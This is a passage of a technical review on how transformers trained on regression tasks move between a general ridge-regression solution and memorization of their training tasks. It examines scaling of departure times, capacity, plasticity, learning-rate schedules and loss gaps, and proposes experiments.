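*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) proves, by constructing weights by hand, that a transformer can approximate ridge regression at every position in a sequence. In the construction, an attention layer performs approximately one step of gradient descent on the penalized squared error. The proof does not show that training finds such weights.

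The best evidence about the weights of trained models comes from Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. They trained transformers with three blocks, each containing an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, on noiseless regression with a small set of tasks. The models first improved on new tasks, then got worse at them as they memorized the training tasks.

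Bernstein and colleagues located the memorized information using the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A small change $\delta$ shifts the output distribution by about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$. Because $F$ is an average over the data, directions that matter for many sequences add up in it, while those that matter for only a few mostly average out. They therefore kept only the part of a layer's weights that lies along the directions with the strongest response.

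In the second block's feed-forward layer, this made predictions worse on memorized tasks and better on new tasks, where it recovered about half the difference between the final model and the best earlier checkpoint. The same operation on the block's attention layer only made predictions worse.

Part of the general solution therefore survives in a model that has memorized, which counts against the idea that a separate solution completely replaces ridge regression. This result is equally consistent with two coexisting circuits and with a general solution that has memorizing corrections added to it. The method locates the memorized information but doesn't show how the network uses it.

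Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied the activations of transformers trained on synthetic problems, including six-dimensional regression with a 16-layer model. They define a task vector as the average activation for long contexts from one training task, minus the average over all tasks. This is different from the regression vector.

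On training tasks, the activation at position $k$ is approximately

$$h_k \approx \mu_k + \sum_{m=1}^{M}\beta_{k,m}\,\theta_m + \nu_k,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average activation at that position, $\theta_m$ is the task vector for task $m$, and $\nu_k$ depends on the current token. The weights $\beta_{k,m}$ are close to the posterior probabilities of the tasks, which are also the weights in the dMMSE formula. On new tasks, the model relies on statistics of the context, such as the ridge estimate. It represents these in directions almost perpendicular to those of the task vectors, and these directions appear only when $M$ is large enough.

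Two nearly perpendicular sets of directions suggest that one network can hold two separate computations, as the circuit account predicts. But Yan and colleagues examine only activations, so their results don't identify the weights that produce either set. Gradual learning could also put later corrections in new directions. Tracking both sets of directions during a transient-ridge run would show whether the posterior weights appear suddenly or develop from the earlier ridge estimate.

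## Why some models never leave the general solution

Above the task-diversity threshold, transformers approach ridge and stay close to it until training ends. This conflicts with a literal reading of the free energy formula, which implies that every transformer trained on a finite number of tasks $M$ should eventually leave ridge, because dMMSE always has lower training loss.

Carroll and colleagues consider four possible reasons. The network might lack the capacity for dMMSE, it might lose its ability to change, training might be too short, or gradient training might differ from Bayesian updating. They reach no firm conclusion from their preliminary analysis. Raventós and colleagues suspect that gradient training favours ridge, but acknowledge that the falling learning rate they used could also affect the result. The times at which models start to leave ridge help narrow down these possibilities.

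### How the departure time grows with $M$

Raventós and colleagues trained their small model for 500,000 steps and for two million steps, with 512 sequences per step. For up to $2^{10}$ tasks, the critical time, when the model is closest to ridge, followed a power law:

$$t_{\text{crit}} \propto M^{0.47}.$$

Doubling the number of tasks therefore delays the departure from ridge by about 39%. Each task then appears half as often, so the model has trained on about 31% fewer sequences per task when it leaves ridge, which means that models don't leave at a fixed number of sequences per task.

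Above $2^{10}$ tasks, the distance to ridge kept falling until the end of the two-million-step run, although the power law predicts an earlier minimum. At $2^{12}$ tasks, for example, the predicted critical time is only 1.9 times that at $2^{10}$. Raventós and colleagues conclude that models on either side of the threshold, which lies between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, learn in fundamentally different ways. The power law stops holding slightly below that threshold.

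A measured critical time can't be longer than the run, though, so the data show only that these models leave ridge after two million steps or not at all. A delay that grows without limit as $M$ approaches some value, as in the Markov chain experiments, could produce the same break.

The critical times of Carroll and colleagues grow faster. They rise from 2,570 steps with 16 tasks to 29,700 steps with 256, which corresponds to an exponent of

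$$\frac{\log(29{,}700/2{,}570)}{\log(256/16)} \approx 0.88.$$

A single power law describes these runs poorly, however, as the separate doublings show.

| Number of tasks | Growth in critical time | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 32 | 1.24-fold | 0.31 |
| 32 to 64 | 2.89-fold | 1.53 |
| 64 to 128 | 1.60-fold | 0.68 |
| 128 to 256 | 2.02-fold | 1.01 |

With one run for each $M$, we can't tell how much of this variation is chance.

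The exponents also depend on how we measure training time. All these critical times fall in the period when the learning rate rises in proportion to the step number, so the summed learning rate grows with the square of the number of steps. If we measure time by that sum instead of by steps, the exponent doubles to about 1.8. Raventós and colleagues increased their learning rate for 250,000 steps. If their critical times also fell in that period, their exponent would double to 0.94.

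The pattern also breaks in the two-layer runs, where the critical time jumps from 39,900 steps with 724 tasks to 145,300 with 1,024, close to the end of the 150,000-step run. For all larger task sets, it is at least 138,000. The models with 362, 512 and 724 tasks end close to ridge but are closest to it in the first 27% of training, so they may have started to leave it very slowly. If so, the change from leaving to staying happens at roughly 1,000 tasks, close to where the pattern breaks in the small model of Raventós and colleagues.

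### Starting to leave and getting halfway

The critical time is when a model starts to depart from ridge. It can differ greatly from the transition time used in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, which is when a model is equally far from the general and memorizing predictors.

Suppose that a model's output is a weighted mix with memorizing share $p$, and that its general part still misses ridge by an independent error. Let $r$ be the mean square of that error and $G$ the mean squared distance between ridge and dMMSE on new tasks. While $p$ is small, the model's squared distance to ridge after $N$ steps is about

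$$r(N) + p(N)^2\,G.$$

The first term falls as the general solution improves, and the second rises as memorization begins. The critical time is when the second term starts to rise faster than the first falls, so it depends on both how quickly the model improves its general solution and how quickly it memorizes.

In the earlier invented run, the memorizing share reached 50% after 19,200 steps. If we add an error of $r = 10\,G/N$, the critical time is about 4,400 steps, when the memorizing share is 2.6%. For the larger invented task set, the model starts to leave the general solution after about 107,000 steps and is halfway to the memorizing solution after 307,000.

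Between these two task sets, the time when the departure starts grows 24-fold, more than the halfway time, which grows 16-fold. Timing a different event therefore doesn't explain why Raventós and colleagues found an exponent well below 1 while the mixing formula predicts faster-than-linear growth. The formula's timing prediction was tested on urns, so it may not carry over to regression.

### Too little training

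The two-million-step run is the best evidence against this explanation. At $2^{12}$ tasks, it supplied 250,000 sequences per task, more than twice as many as the two-layer model with 128 tasks had received when it started to diverge from ridge, and far more than a learner needs to estimate the task vectors. The threshold still stayed between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$. Models above the threshold had nearly the same learning curves as a model trained on unlimited tasks and ended about as far from ridge.

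Carroll and colleagues point out that in the two-layer runs, too, models around their threshold have critical times well before the end of training. If training were too short, we would expect the critical time to approach the end of the run gradually as $M$ grows, but it jumps instead.

Evidence from other problems is less clear. A transformer trained on 512 urns needed millions of steps to get halfway to memorizing, so a run of ordinary length would have ended before the transition. This slow drift towards memorizing at high task diversity seems to conflict with the regression results, in which models above the task diversity threshold only get closer to ridge regression.

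Both observations could be correct, because they use different measures. The relative distance compares a model's distances to the two predictors, so it can rise while the model gets closer to both. For example, if the predictors are one unit apart, a model that is 0.3 from the general predictor and 1.1 from the memorizing one has a relative distance of 0.10. If these distances fall to 0.2 and 0.9, the relative distance rises to 0.15, even though the model is closer to the general predictor. Checking the absolute distances in the same runs would show whether this happens.

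### Too little capacity

Training can favor leaving ridge only if the transformer can compute an approximation to dMMSE that does better than ridge on the training tasks. For any fixed network, there must be some number of tasks $M$ above which it can't compute one. Carroll and colleagues note that for this to explain their main model's behavior, the limit would have to be about 256 tasks. They don't rule this out, although the model has 2.65 million weights.

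If storage were the limit, different networks should reach that limit at a similar number of weights per stored value. We can check this by dividing each network's weight count by $8M$, the number of entries in its task vectors. The weight counts for the first three models are estimates for standard transformers of the same width and depth.

| Model | Weights | $M$ at which it stays near ridge | Weights per task entry |
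|---|---|---|---|
| Small (4 layers) | 0.2 million | $2^{12}$ | 6 |
| Base (8 layers) | 1.6 million | $2^{15}$ | 6 |
| Large (12 layers) | 9.4 million | about $2^{14}$ | 72 |
| Two-layer | 2.65 million | 1,024 (from critical times) | 320 |

The small and base models agree closely, as the storage explanation predicts, but the other two do not. The large model has six times as many weights as the base model but no higher threshold. Raventós and colleagues trained it at a learning rate of 0.0001 instead of the usual 0.001, which might have kept its threshold from rising. In the two-layer experiments, the threshold rose only slightly between networks of width 128 and 512, although the wider network has roughly sixteen times as many weights.

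Besides storing the tasks, a network that computes dMMSE must compare each one with the context and turn the results into an average. This may take several layers, which would explain the low threshold of the wide two-layer model. The Markov chain experiments also suggest that capacity for computation matters. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* concludes that the bottleneck there is mainly in turning the task vector into predictions, and less in identifying the chain.

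A more direct test would train a network to imitate dMMSE for a large task set, then continue with ordinary training. If the network can't imitate dMMSE closely enough to beat ridge, it probably lacks the capacity. If it can, and then stays near dMMSE during ordinary training, the difficulty is in getting there from ridge. If it learns to imitate dMMSE but then returns to ridge, gradient training must favour ridge for some other reason.

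### Loss of plasticity

A network's weights might become hard to change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that there could be a brief period early in training when the tradeoff between loss and complexity determines the solution. A model that is still near ridge when this period ends would stay there, or leave much more slowly.

The LLC estimates give this idea some preliminary support. In every run, the LLC falls late in training, possibly because many weights collapse to zero, and the critical times reach this period at very roughly the threshold. The models trained on 182 and 256 tasks, which move only part of the way from ridge to dMMSE, also fit the idea.

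But the timing matches only loosely, and the evidence for weight collapse comes from a smaller network. The transformer that kept up with slowly drifting tasks stayed adaptable for most of its run, but it had been close to dMMSE since early in training, so it doesn't show whether a model can still leave ridge after staying there for a long time.

To test whether loss of plasticity explains the threshold, one could train a model for 150,000 steps on unlimited tasks, then continue training it on a fixed set of 64. If it specialized as quickly as a model switched much earlier, loss of plasticity would not be the explanation. If it stayed near the ridge solution even with so few tasks, neither capacity nor a small loss gap could be the cause.

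### A falling learning rate

In the two-million-step run by Raventós and colleagues, the learning rate rose for 250,000 steps and then fell steadily to zero. It was below a tenth of its maximum for the last 175,000 steps, so a model that would otherwise have left the ridge regression solution near the end of training might have barely changed.

This can't account for most of the longer run. Its learning rate was above half the maximum for a million steps, twice the length of the entire shorter run. Both schedules are triangular with the same peak, so the longer run also has four times the summed learning rate.

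The two-layer runs are better evidence, since Carroll and colleagues kept the learning rate at its maximum after the first 50,000 steps, and their models still stayed near ridge when $M$ was large. Ridge can therefore persist without a falling learning rate, although a falling rate could still affect the exact threshold. In some of the urn and regression runs, lowering the learning rate moved models towards the memorizing solution.

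### The size of the loss gap

If ridge and dMMSE gave nearly the same predictions, switching from ridge to dMMSE would barely lower a model's loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* notes that the transition time can then approach infinity, so the model keeps the general solution however long it trains.

We can estimate the gap at the threshold by counting bits. Sixteen pairs carry an average of

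$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\det\left(I_D + \frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}\right)\right]$$

bits of information about a task drawn from the Gaussian, where $X$ contains all sixteen inputs. In the standard eight-dimensional problem with a noise variance of 0.25, this is about 22 bits. It is also the extra log loss that a Bayesian predictor with a Gaussian prior has over a whole sequence, compared with a predictor that is given the task. A Bayesian predictor with a list of $M$ tasks has an extra loss of at most $\log_2 M$ bits, because that is enough to identify any task on the list.

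At the base model's threshold, $\log_2 M$ is at most 15, so knowing the task list still saves at least 7 bits per sequence. In the two-layer experiments, the noise is lower and the sixteen pairs carry about 26 bits, so with 1,024 tasks the saving is at least 16 bits. These figures are only a guide because the transformers minimize squared error instead of log loss, but they suggest that the loss gap is still substantial when models stop leaving ridge.

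### Gradient training and the posterior

A gap this large makes it harder for the Bayesian account to explain why ridge persists. Take the two-layer model with 1,024 tasks. A saving of 16 bits is about 11 in the natural-logarithm units of the free energy formula. The LLC of any solution is at most half the number of weights, because the loss near a smooth minimum can't rise faster than quadratically. The LLC gap between dMMSE and ridge is therefore at most about 1.3 million. This puts the crossing at

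$$\frac{n}{\log n} \le \frac{1{,}300{,}000}{11} \approx 118{,}000,$$

or no more than about 1.7 million sequences. Training supplies that many in about 1,700 steps, yet the model was still close to ridge after 150,000.

This calculation ignores the lower-order terms of the free energy, which could be large in a network with millions of weights. It also assumes that the network can compute dMMSE accurately. If it can, and the lower-order terms don't change the result, each training sequence must count for less than a ninetieth of a Bayesian observation. The mixing formula includes such a discount, but its size is fitted to the transformer's behaviour.

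Carroll and colleagues describe the threshold as a possible case of "non-Bayesian pre-training", meaning that the network's weights don't follow the posterior as data accumulate. Earlier researchers had instead called the resulting in-context predictions non-Bayesian. Under the newer description, researchers have to explain how training selects a solution rather than how the model uses its context.

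One difference from Bayesian updating is that gradient training has to change the weights step by step. If we could adjust a model's predictions directly, it would have no difficulty leaving ridge. Suppose the prediction is $(1-s)$ times ridge's plus $s$ times dMMSE's. The training loss is then

$$L(s) = L(\text{dMMSE}) + (1-s)^2\,\Delta L,$$

where $\Delta L$ is the loss gap. This falls steadily as $s$ goes from 0 to 1, and it falls fastest at ridge. Any barrier must therefore come from the way the weights determine the predictions. For example, storing a few tasks imprecisely might increase the loss until the circuit that uses them works. The posterior can skip such intermediate states, which may be why it reached the hexagon solution in the small network of Chen and colleagues while training never did.

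### Implicit regularization

Raventós and colleagues suggest that some form of implicit regularization keeps models near ridge. Implicit regularization is a preference for certain solutions that comes from the training method, without a penalty in the loss. Weight decay lowers the threshold, so implicit regularization could plausibly have the same effect. Weight decay isn't necessary, since Carroll and colleagues didn't use it.

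Experiments by Raventós and colleagues count against a common explanation for such a preference, the randomness of training batches. Larger batches give less noisy gradients, so if this randomness were the main cause, changing the batch size should change which models stay near ridge. In their runs, a fourfold change in batch size made no difference when the total amount of data stayed the same.

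The starting weights, the optimizer or the architecture may also make training favor the general solution. But calling this preference implicit regularization without identifying its source mostly restates the observation that training stays at a solution with a higher loss. Raventós and colleagues trained almost all their models at a learning rate of 0.001, so their results don't show whether the threshold depends on the learning rate. Varying the learning rate while keeping its sum over the run constant would be a useful test.

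### Longer runs and larger networks

The accounts of transient ridge make different predictions about what would happen to a model above the threshold.

| Account | Much longer run | Much larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and learning coefficient | The model eventually leaves ridge at any finite $M$ | Unclear, because the LLCs of both solutions depend on the architecture |
| Weighted mix | The model leaves, but the time grows without limit as the loss gap closes | The model leaves earlier if wider networks penalize complexity less |
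| Competing circuits with limited storage | The model stays if $M$ exceeds the storage limit | The limit rises, so the model may leave |
| Gradual learning of dMMSE | The model leaves, but later if its tasks are closer to Gaussian | No direct prediction |

The existing runs don't clearly support one account over the others. A storage limit best fits the fixed threshold in the two-million-step run, but the other accounts allow the model to leave the general solution later. Making the base model wider didn't visibly raise its threshold, so a storage limit can explain that result only if the limit depends on something other than width, such as depth.

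A decisive experiment would need a constant learning rate and several runs at each $M$, with values of $M$ above and below the break at about 1,000 tasks. A finite run cannot prove that a model will never leave ridge, but it can show that the model did not leave by a predicted time. Researchers could fit the mixing formula to models with a few hundred tasks and use it to predict when a model with 2,000 tasks should be halfway to dMMSE. If that model were still approaching ridge at ten times the predicted step, a slower version of the same transition would no longer plausibly explain its behavior.
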